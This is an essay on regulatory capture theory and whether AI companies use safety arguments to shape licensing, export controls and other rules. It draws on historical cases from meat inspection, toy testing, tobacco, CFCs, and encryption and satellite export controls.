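# Regulatory capture and AI safety advocacy in licensing rules and export controls

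## What regulatory capture means and how safety arguments fit it

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules are bent to serve the interests of the firms they govern. Scholars have debated it for decades, mostly over railways, airlines, banks and medicines, and now also over artificial intelligence. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that fears about AI safety give established AI companies "the moral and political justification" to seek rules that hurt their competitors. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere, but says the companies benefit from the advocates' campaigns anyway.

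### Regulation as something an industry wants

For most of the twentieth century, economists explained regulation as the state's way of correcting problems such as a monopoly overcharging or a factory polluting a river. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued instead, in *The theory of economic regulation*, that firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. As a rule, he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which then ensures that the rules work mainly for its own benefit.

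Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state. One is money, such as the $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies that US airlines had received through 1968. Another is control over who enters the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to suppress substitutes, as butter producers wanted with margarine. Finally, it may want the state to fix prices at levels the firms could not maintain by themselves.

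Entry control matters most for the AI debate, and Stigler used quotas on imported oil to explain why firms prefer it to cash. The quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, and refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash. But new refiners could have claimed a share of a cash subsidy, whereas a quota keeps the gain among existing firms. Stigler hypothesized more generally that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

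A democracy can tolerate such a policy because it costs each person little. Five billion dollars, spread over some 200 million Americans, came to about $25 each. Hardly anyone campaigns over $25, and few people even learn that the quota exists, but it may decide a refiner's profit for the year. Stigler took the underlying idea from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). According to ProMarket (2021), a compact group of producers is better at acting together than consumers are. Maria Rosa Borges explains why in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law whether or not they helped pay for the campaign, so each is tempted to let the others pay. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit is large enough to make paying worthwhile, and members who want the same thing also agree more easily.

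Voting makes the problem worse because voters have less reason than consumers to inform themselves. A traveller who chooses between train and plane lives with the result, whereas a voter picks one representative every few years to settle hundreds of questions at once. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten organised opponents, and the people who mildly disliked each favour will not turn out in large numbers to re-elect that representative. R Street adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company are even weaker than consumers, because they have no lobbyist.

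Stigler's best test concerned truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every US state had them, and the railways, which were losing freight to trucks, had an interest in keeping them tight. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where more of the highways had a high-quality surface. The last result is hard to explain by capture alone. Heavy trucks damage bad roads, and legislators seem to have taken this into account. A second test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results. Over half the coefficients were not statistically significant, and Stigler himself said that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the famous sentence as the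 main example.

Stigler's Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman made the most important correction in 1976. In his model, as Borges summarises it, a legislator wants votes, which both consumers and the industry can supply. Political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), falls as the price consumers pay, *p*, rises and grows as the industry's profit, *π*, rises. The legislator lets the price rise only until the support lost through one more cent equals the support gained through the extra profit, so the price normally settles between the competitive level and the monopoly level.

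Regulation does not always favor the largest firms. Small oil refiners were numerous and had representatives in Congress too, and when the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory has no role for people who want a rule because they think it will do good. Peltzman admits this, according to another ProMarket essay, which cites Greenpeace and the Sierra Club as groups that shape environmental rules for reasons the theory cannot easily explain. The essay adds that special interests too often use a legitimate public demand for their own purposes. Critics say AI safety advocates are being used in this way. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of how this happens.

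Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976. Some of the industry representatives he met were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of the rules, though he had expected businesses to oppose costly regulation. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, whose churches condemned drinking, lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because their legal competitors had to close for one day a week.

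Yandle's theory gives no reason to look down on the Baptists, who may have believed what they preached and may have been right about alcohol. Bootleggers benefit more from honest, persuasive Baptists than from frauds, and Yandle thought such coalitions succeed best where there is a broad public concern for the law to address.

Sixteen years later, in a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that the two groups want different things from the text of the law. Baptists might have welcomed a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers needed people to keep drinking and cared about who could sell. The Baptists also continued to help the bootleggers by watching that the authorities enforced the closing hours. Yandle therefore advises checking which technology a rule prescribes, whether it treats new plants more harshly than old ones, and whom it exempts.

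People who apply this analogy to AI tend to overlook that a large developer asking for licensing would need a licence itself. Bootleggers were already criminals, so the closing laws did not meaningfully constrain them. The developer benefits only if licensing burdens its competitors more, which depends on how the legislature writes the rule. Economists call seeking this kind of advantage "raising rivals' costs".

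### What counts as capture

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Others attached it to him, and its meaning has shifted since. In a narrow sense, which Borges takes from Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field, regulated firms manipulate the agencies that are supposed to supervise them. Borges also describes a broader sense, in which capture occurs when any group with a stake in a policy spends effort and money to get the outcome it wants.

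Neither the broad nor the narrow sense of regulatory capture quite fits AI. The broad sense covers nearly all lobbying, including lobbying by charities, while the narrow sense leaves out companies that shape a bill before there is any agency to manipulate.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) offers a more usable definition. Regulation is captured when, in law or in application, it consistently moves away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry through the industry's own intent and action. An industry that gains from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a good rule happens to suit it has not captured the regulator. Showing that the industry had a motive is not enough to prove capture either. Carpenter and Moss compare the careless analyst to a detective who would convict a son of murder because he had quarrelled with his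 father, and they set a three-part standard of evidence that few published accusations meet.

They also note that "regulated industry" is shorthand, since unions or activists can also shape a rule in their favor. The qualification matters for computer chips because export limits restrain the chip maker, not an AI developer that lobbies for those limits.

Capture can be strong or weak. A regulation is worth having if its benefits minus its costs are at least some cutoff. Capture causes a further loss, and it is strong if that loss pushes the total below the cutoff and weak if it does not. For example, with a cutoff of zero, a hypothetical safety rule might prevent $10 billion of harm, cost $4 billion to run and lose $3 billion through favours to established firms. Capture removes nearly a third of the rule's benefit, but it is weak because the public is still $3 billion better off with the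 rule. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. This is an informed guess, because their evidence comes mostly from American agencies and Dal Bó had found evidence on the whole subject scarce.

Capture can also weaken regulation. Moss and Carpenter use the term *corrosive capture* for cases in which firms weaken, delay or block rules that would serve the public interest. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, they judge that this is now probably much more common than the kind Stigler described. One reason is that firms can agree on it more easily, since weaker rules save money for every company in an industry, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner accepts the observation but concludes that the word "capture" is no longer useful, because firms today mostly want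 regulators to leave them alone. Moss and Carpenter keep the word and broaden its meaning, so an AI company is open to the same suspicion whether it fights a safety law or asks for one.

### Four legal tools

The AI disputes are about a few kinds of legal rule. A **licensing** rule forbids an activity until a government body permits it. Stigler considered the occupational licence an effective barrier to entry because practising without one is a crime.

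An **export control** forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or giving foreigners access to them, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on AI chips. Such a rule can hurt the domestic industry that loses foreign customers and help another domestic industry whose foreign competitors lose a supplier.

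A **compute threshold** limits a legal duty to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. This spares small developers, which counts against the usual argument that regulation keeps new competitors out, but whoever sets the number also chooses which firms the law will bind.

**Preemption** means that federal law overrides state law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google calling for preemption of state laws on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, and OpenAI complaining that a patchwork of rules could slow innovation. One national rule may well be better than fifty conflicting ones, but Carpenter and Moss also count preemption among the tools of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and borrowers lost those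 protections. The effect of preemption depends heavily on whether Congress replaces the state laws it removes.

### Why safety rules are exposed

Capture can occur without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that it often works through unequal expertise, officials who move between agency and industry, and the power to decide what gets discussed. Safety regulation leaves plenty of room for capture through unequal expertise, because the people who best understand how an advanced AI model behaves mostly work for the company that built it, and legislators have to ask them. R Street worries that companies will use this advantage to shape legal categories so that the costs fall on others.

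Regulators' dependence on industry plausibly makes capture easier, but it also makes capture harder to prove. Moss and Carpenter report work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggesting that regulators in complex fields may write rules that look friendly to industry while honestly pursuing the public interest, because they need the industry's knowledge. Those rules may still be better for the public than a ban or no rule at all.

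Uncertainty about the harm adds to the difficulty. Officials can count road deaths before and after a new rule on brakes. But if the feared accident has never happened, it is hard to tell a necessary precaution from a useless one that only a large company can afford. Dickinson (2026) argues against most technology-specific law in *Law Proofing the Future* and stresses that regulators must guess where a technology is going. The same uncertainty also helps a company that calls the danger small and wants no rule.

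Public concern about safety also gives politicians a reason to support safety rules. In a Harris poll that Carpenter and Moss cite, 73 percent of Americans wanted stricter regulation of food safety and 70 percent wanted it for medicines. R Street cites a Pew survey in which 57 percent rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. A politician who opposes a safety bill risks being blamed for the next accident, while one who supports it can help a company without appearing to. In R Street's account, this political cover is what makes the safety cause valuable to an established firm. The argument has some merit, but it is weaker if firms defeat or dilute safety rules as often as Moss and Carpenter think they do.

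### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI and capture tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether the danger is real, whether the person warning of it is sincere, and whom the proposed rule would benefit. Answering one does not settle the others. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes later work in which Peltzman notes that even rules that improve health or safety can hold back competition. American law, for example, protects patients by requiring proof that a new drug is safe and effective, but this requirement also favors large companies, which can afford that proof far more easily than small ones can.

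R Street's essay shows what goes wrong when the questions merge. It argues that AI safety laws create openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That may be true, but the magnitude of the risks is most of *B* in the sum above, and without it nobody can conclude from "established firms would gain" that "the legislature should not pass this". R Street still ends by preferring private arrangements, such as insurance and voluntary standards, to public regulation. Its evidence about the companies mainly shows that they have a motive. Competition is fierce, the technical lead has passed among five or six firms, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. These are good reasons to want protection, but they do not establish that any particular company has shaped any particular rule in its favor.

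Public quarrels focus mostly on sincerity, but it does little to settle whether a rule is any good, because people can be right or wrong about a danger whatever their motives. Sincerity does matter in deciding whether to call the outcome capture. Carpenter and Moss require that the industry *knowingly* push regulation away from the public interest. Suppose an AI company honestly thinks that licensing will prevent a disaster and successfully lobbies for it, but is mistaken, and the licence mostly keeps competitors out. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the rule is bad but is not the result of capture. R Street would call it capture, since in its view the alliance need not be cynical for the results to be the same.

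## Past safety rules that helped established firms

A company's motive, a rule's effect and the reality of the danger are easier to tell apart once the rule has produced results. In four well-known cases, involving meat, toys, cigarettes and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, a large company saw some benefit in a safety rule. In a fifth, export controls on encryption and satellites hurt the largest domestic firms.

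### Meat inspection

In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago packing houses that featured diseased cattle, poisoned rats and workers who fell into cooking vats. Sinclair, a socialist, wanted to expose the treatment of the workers, but his readers worried more about their food. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two officials to investigate. Their report, *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), described workers shovelling meat off filthy wooden floors and piling it on rarely washed tables. The officials watched a freshly killed hog fall from its rail and slide partway into a men's privy. Two employees hung it up with the other carcasses without cleaning it.

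An 1891 law had already put federal inspectors in the big plants, but they examined animals only at slaughter. They did not know what later went into a can, even though the packers labelled the can as inspected.

Senator Albert Beveridge proposed to extend inspection to prepared meat, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules, and make the packers pay. Roosevelt wanted a fee on each animal, which he put at no more than eight cents, because he feared that a future Congress could otherwise defeat the law by underfunding it.

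The packers fought hardest over who would pay for inspection. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, quotes Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the large Chicago firms, telling a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it wanted, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Wilson also complained that small packers without inspectors had a "tremendous advantage", because nobody condemned their diseased animals. The packers' allies in the House rewrote the bill so that taxpayers paid for inspection. Rothbard writes in *The Meat-Packing Myth* that the packers also escaped a requirement to print the canning date on their products.

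Who paid for inspection affected competition as well as the packers' costs. Under the new law, a plant needed federal inspection to sell meat across state lines, but the department had a limited sum to spend on inspectors. Newman cites a contemporary trade journal's report that the department could turn away a firm too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector". That firm then had to give up its interstate business. A fee per animal would have given a small plant at least some means of paying for its own inspector. The sanitary rules also favored large firms, whose plants were more modern. For example, packers needed separate facilities for pure and compound lard, and a small firm had fewer sales over which to spread that cost.

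The historian Gabriel Kolko made the 1906 meat inspection law the standard example of big business welcoming regulation. He wrote in 1963 that the large packers "were warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors". Rothbard, a free-market economist, repeats Kolko's account and traces the packers' interest to the 1880s, when European countries banned American meat on health grounds and the packers hoped a government certificate would reopen those markets. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, dislikes the law as much as they did but thinks Kolko overstated the packers' support for it. In his account, the packers were on the defensive throughout 1906, supported the bill only after changing it, and never lobbied for a government-run cartel.

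Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 meat inspection law to the antitrust act of 1890 and argues that both partly reflected fear of the Chicago packers. Cheap refrigerated beef was driving local slaughterhouses out of business, and farmers worried about selling their cattle to a few powerful buyers. On this reading, small established firms used a health law to protect themselves from the large packers.

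In *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle*, Wade credits the 1906 meat inspection law to the public, whose disgust prompted Beveridge to act and forced Congress to pay attention. This is compatible with most of what Newman found. Congress passed the law that June because of public outrage, and it had taxpayers fund the inspections because the packers lobbied for that.

The law's effect on small packers is much less certain than Kolko's followers suggest. Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and that the Chicago firms' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919. But Farrington (1908), in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, gives official figures that are hard to reconcile with such a steep decline. The Bureau of Animal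 Industry, where Farrington was assistant chief, inspected 163 establishments in the year before the Act and 708 in the year after. Rothbard's own figures also show growth, from 1,080 packing establishments in 1899 to 1,641 in 1909, with the share of production from firms outside the top three rising from 65 percent in 1905 to 78 percent in 1909.

These sources count different things, since one company can own several plants and many plants never sold outside their state. They do not refute Newman outright, but the claim that the Act crushed small packers needs better evidence. The rise to 69 percent also spans the First World War, when European governments bought huge amounts of American meat, and the share had fallen to 58 percent by 1929.

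Small butchers could also avoid federal inspection, because the Act exempted retail butchers and did not cover meat that stayed within a state. Farrington estimated that butchers slaughtered about 26 million animals in 1907 without federal inspection. He also cited a survey by Indiana's board of health, in which only 23 of 327 uninspected slaughterhouses met the state's standards. Many of the packers' competitors were dirty, although the packers also had a commercial reason to complain about them.

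Newman doubts that the danger justified the law, since cooking destroys the parasites and germs in diseased meat. Reynolds and Neill had heard the same defence from the packers' floor superintendents, and answered that much of the meat went into sausages and smoked products that people ate uncooked. Olmstead and Rhode (2019), in *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States*, find "little evidence" that any industry captured the Bureau of Animal Industry before the Second World War. They think the Bureau often influenced industry instead, as business leaders came to see that disease control was good for trade. The packers won a valuable concession in 1906, but on this evidence the public was probably still better off with the law.

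### Toy testing

In 2007 several dozen companies recalled children's products, many of them because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Mattel, the largest American toy maker, had six recalls covering more than two million toys, according to the Center for Environmental Health's *Third-Party Safety Tests Not Required by Mattel*. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also required manufacturers to have an independent laboratory test products made for children aged 12 and under.

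Testing a toy design costs about the same however many toys the maker sells. If the test costs $1,000, a workshop that makes 200 of the toy adds $5 to the cost of each, while a company that makes two million adds a twentieth of a cent. Small makers with many designs and short production runs fare worst, whether or not anyone intended this.

The Act also allowed a company to use its own laboratory if it could show that the laboratory was "firewalled", meaning protected from pressure from the rest of the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel* reported in 2009 that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had quietly granted this status to seven Mattel laboratories, the first approved under the new law. The following April, the CPSC approved four more company laboratories, two of them Mattel's. In Compliance Magazine put the total at eleven, so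 Mattel owned nine of them.

Small competitors were furious that Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could now do its own testing. Learning Resources' *CPSIA* (2010), a blog by an educational toy company that opposed the Act, sarcastically congratulated "little Mattel" on its relief and complained that in-house testing cost a fraction of what independent laboratories charged. In-house testing was also faster. Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs* reported that outside laboratories were struggling to keep up with the work.

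In its defence, the commission said that Mattel had shown its own testing would protect consumers at least as well as an outside laboratory would, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Mattel had gone two years without another lead recall by the time of the first approval, and the commissioners approved the second group of laboratories unanimously. Any company with a suitable laboratory could apply under the firewall provision, and a printing company in China obtained approval in the same vote as Mattel. But the provision did not help makers that could not afford a laboratory.

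In August 2011, Congress allowed companies with no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products to register as small-batch manufacturers. If a registered company made no more than 7,500 units of a product, it could skip outside testing of that product for some requirements. It still needed outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint. That October, the commission still approved its general testing rules. Adler (2011), in *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, defended the principle that companies should check children's products carefully before selling them.

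When the CPSC later reviewed the burden in its *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, commenters said the agency's guidance for small businesses had reduced the cost of testing, though some still wanted more exemptions. The number of accepted laboratories has also grown, from nearly 250 in 2010 to more than 600 by the CPSC's current count, and the added competition should help small customers.

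The Act took effect during a deep recession, so it is hard to tell how many toy makers it put out of business. The evidence of harm is mainly testing costs and complaints from affected companies. The costs at least are credible, since the commission's own staff had reached similar figures. Showing that Mattel wrote the law for its own benefit is harder, though Mattel did benefit from a provision that suited a company of its size. The rules for small makers improved only after three years of protest.

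### Cigarettes and the products already on sale

In 2009, when cigarettes were killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, Congress put them under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Philip Morris, the largest company selling them, had asked it to. *Thank You for Regulating*, an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, recounts that Philip Morris had fought FDA supervision up to the Supreme Court but reversed its policy in February 2000 and began to seek regulation. Some public-health advocates believed the company had changed, while others saw only self-interest. The article argues that the company's support for FDA regulation helped the company and harmed the agency.

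Philip Morris at first wanted a weaker bill than health groups did. In *If Philip Morris is Serious About…*, the anti-smoking group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accused the company of playing a cynical public relations game and urged it to endorse the stronger bill that the American Cancer Society and others supported. The two sides eventually came together. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the later bill as the result of long negotiations that tried to balance the interests of health groups and Philip Morris. The case closely fits the bootleggers and Baptists pattern, except that here the two groups negotiated with each other. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation* reports that lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, were handing out summaries of the 2007 bill before its sponsors had introduced it.

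The Act required FDA review before a company could sell a new tobacco product. It defined "new" as anything not on the American market on 15 February 2007, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. A Marlboro variety on sale that day could stay on the market without review, an exemption known as *grandfathering*. A later product had to pass a test of its effect on public health, or its maker had to show that it was substantially equivalent to an older one.

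Legislators have practical reasons to grandfather existing products. An agency cannot review thousands of them at once, and banning cigarettes would have left tens of millions of addicted smokers without a legal supply. But the exemption most benefits the companies with the largest sales on the cut-off date. According to Investor's Business Daily, Philip Morris then had about 51 percent of the American market and Reynolds American, the maker of Camel, had about 28 percent. Both kept their existing brands, but Reynolds lost much of its chance to catch up by introducing new ones, and companies founded later had no existing brands to exempt. The Act also restricted advertising, which challengers need more than famous brands do.

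Philip Morris's rivals said at the time that the tobacco bill would reduce competition. Oneindia (2007) reported that some of them called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades, while Altria's lawyer said that supporting it would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as a responsible company. When the Act passed, a competitor quoted in CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound* complained that it would lock in the market share of its largest rival. These rivals had their own profits to protect, and some would have opposed any FDA regulation.

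Philip Morris still held roughly half of the cigarette market a decade later. This fits the prediction that the market would freeze, but the company had also held about half before the Act, and smokers are loyal to their brands. Analysts quoted by Oneindia also thought Philip Morris wanted lower legal risk, more predictable regulation and a way to bring less harmful products to market. If it was serious about those products, it had accepted a burden on its own future products as well as on its competitors'.

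The clause is easier to criticise on health grounds. A new product needs the FDA's permission to go on sale even if it is less harmful than a cigarette, while older cigarettes need no such permission. The agency can still set standards for old products, but the entry rule is strictest for products that might replace them.

### CFCs and DuPont's substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They also destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and cataracts. DuPont, the world's largest producer, resisted controls for years. *Du Pont*, a critique by the environmental group Greenpeace, quotes the company saying that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". But DuPont came to support international limits, which governments agreed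 on in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In March 1988 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes DuPont's shift to supporting limits on CFCs largely to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising substitutes. But the substitutes cost more, and few customers would pay extra while anyone could still sell CFCs. A worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont could not do alone, and would bind its foreign competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and to the threat of US regulation, which would have hurt DuPont while sparing producers abroad.

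*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates the expiry of the CFC patents to the 1940s, some forty years before DuPont turned against CFCs in the 1980s. The popular claim that DuPont changed its mind because its patents were running out therefore does not fit the dates, though the expired patents help explain why CFCs were a low-margin business.

The United States also grandfathered established CFC producers. It gave out its shrinking production allowances according to how much each firm had made in 1986, so these producers got a valuable right for free. Scarcity then pushed up the price of what they could still sell. Congress taxed the chemicals in 1989, partly to recover the windfall. The market for replacements stayed open, however. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a race that included small companies such as Petroferm, a Florida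 firm developing a new solvent.

The Montreal Protocol gave the public what it needed. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), it has halted 99 percent of global production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenpeace complained that DuPont wanted to control the market for substitutes, which may well be true. Greenpeace was also right to worry about the substitutes themselves, because some turned out to be strong greenhouse gases that governments later had to agree to phase down too.

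Scholars still disagree about how much credit or blame the companies deserve. Falkner (2005) examines whether business had a pervasive influence over ozone policy, and Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont's interests shaped the treaty. INSEAD (2026), in a business-school case study, asks why DuPont had not acted in the early 1970s, when scientists first uncovered the damage. This is the most awkward question for anyone who presents DuPont as a model, because the commercial interest that helped the treaty along in the late 1980s had favored delay for more than a decade before.

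### Encryption and satellites

Export controls address a different danger, which is what a foreign government or criminal might do with the product. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition because intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. American software companies could freely export only weak products, typically with 40-bit keys, and a French student broke one such key in about eight days in 1995. The companies lobbied against the controls for years because foreign customers could see that they were getting an inferior version. The government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996 and lifted most of the limits in 2000.

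This policy clearly hurt established software firms, though it is hard to say how much. The industry predicted billions of dollars in lost sales, but American companies still led the world software market when the limits ended.

The satellite controls did more visible damage. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed soon after launch, and members of Congress later accused American manufacturers of helping China improve its missiles while investigating such failures. In 1998 Congress reclassified all satellites and their parts as weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. Licensing moved to the State Department in March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Responsibility had previously passed back and forth between the State and Commerce departments, according to The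 Space Review.

The American share of the market fell sharply, but estimates of the fall vary. Via Satellite (2000) counted contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Terra Daily reported a study of California's manufacturers. Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) used figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also discussed another study's figures, and Breaking Defense cited a further CSIS estimate.

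| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite (2000) | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| Terra Daily | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Via Satellite (2006) | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after the change) |
| CSIS | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (by 2008) |

Some of the variation comes from the small number of orders. Terra Daily's study counted 13 new orders for Californian manufacturers in 2000 and 16 for European ones. If these made up most of the market, as the study's 45 percent figure implies, each order accounted for about three percentage points of market share. One bad year is therefore weak evidence, but the share was still low several years later.

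The main dispute is over how much of this the controls caused. The most telling evidence, from The Space Review, is that no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to the American controls after the change, and Chinese buyers turned to European suppliers instead. Via Satellite's 2006 report adds that foreign governments set contract deadlines that no company could meet if it had to wait for State Department approval. The French manufacturer Alcatel raised its share from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

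At the same time, worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and European competitors were improving. Via Satellite (2008) partly blamed the decline on American companies moving work abroad. Even the 2006 report, which blames export controls in its headline, says they did not cause all of it. The controls probably caused a substantial part. But figures such as the $21 billion in lost revenue that an industry association claimed for 1999 to 2009 depend on guessing what American firms would have sold without the controls.

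The security benefit is even harder to measure, because there is no record of missile improvements that never happened. But in 2011, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), the departments of State and Defense preliminarily concluded that communications satellites could come off the munitions list, under certain conditions, without threatening national security. Most commercial satellites came off the list in 2014, about fifteen years after the controls began.

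### What the cases share and where they differ

Large companies seldom started these campaigns. The Chicago packers, Philip Morris and DuPont had all resisted regulation before they supported it, and they changed sides when some rule looked likely or when their existing business was becoming less attractive. Their influence shows mostly in details such as who paid the inspector, which date separated old products from new ones, and how much each producer could still make. Stigler argued that few voters learn about details of this kind.

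Established CFC producers and cigarette makers both gained from grandfathering, but only the CFC rule steadily removed the dangerous product from the market. CFC producers received rights that shrank to nothing, and Congress taxed the profits in the meantime. The exemption for cigarettes had no end date.

Alcatel's case shows the risk of inferring capture from who gained. The company doubled its market share thanks in part to an American law, but Congress passed that law out of fear of China and over the objections of the American satellite industry. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a gain without capture. Philip Morris comes much closer to meeting the standard, because it helped negotiate the bill and its advantage followed from the text. Calling that Act captured would still require showing that the public could have had a better one.

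## How companies bring safety arguments to AI policymakers

AI companies are lobbying while legislators are still working out what the danger is, so the companies have chances to influence a rule long before anyone writes it. By contrast, when Philip Morris asked for regulation, nobody seriously disputed that cigarettes killed people.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank researchers in the United States and Europe. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers worry about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Academic capture,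 in which companies influence the researchers whom policymakers consult, came up in 10, and information management, or choosing what to disclose and what to withhold, came up in 9.

Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through personal referrals and contacted nobody who then worked for a company that builds general-purpose AI models. The counts therefore reflect how outsiders see these companies, and the list may have prompted some answers. But informed outsiders are among the better sources available, because much of this influence leaves no public record.

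### Defining the problem

Companies that warn about AI's dangers also help shape the rules meant to address them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safety measures it would take as its models became more capable, and several developers agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. Experts told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might welcome this because a law that copies its existing practices costs it little extra, while its competitors must pay to reach the same level. Such a law raises rivals' costs, but sensible standards often spread the same way, and Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial.

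Most of the experts feared instead that industry influence would leave the public with weak rules or none, for example through exemptions for particular companies or by moving duties from the developers of a model to the businesses that use it. Some also feared rules that would serve certain goals and neglect others. They had mostly heard companies argue against regulation, for example by claiming that it would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China.

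Only three of the interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three experts doubted it was happening. One said that developers had not yet turned their models into successful products and so had no reason to keep competitors out. That argument was more persuasive in early 2024 than it is now. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy at all.

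These answers are hard to reconcile with R Street's view that safety fears help established AI companies win rules against their competitors. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) makes the same charge and adds that talk of human extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful. It also says such talk lets the company appear to ask for regulation while avoiding rules on existing harms, such as low pay and stolen data. If safety arguments were the industry's main way of influencing policy, companies should be using them often.

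*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined which arguments appear in the news, using 100 articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum, and the other 75 came from Reuters. The Reuters articles covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act and three international AI summits. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms of capture it reported. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

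The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. They also recorded the arguments people in the articles used to justify these practices. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15, and appeals to the national interest. None of the eleven recurring arguments was that AI is dangerous and needs strict rules.

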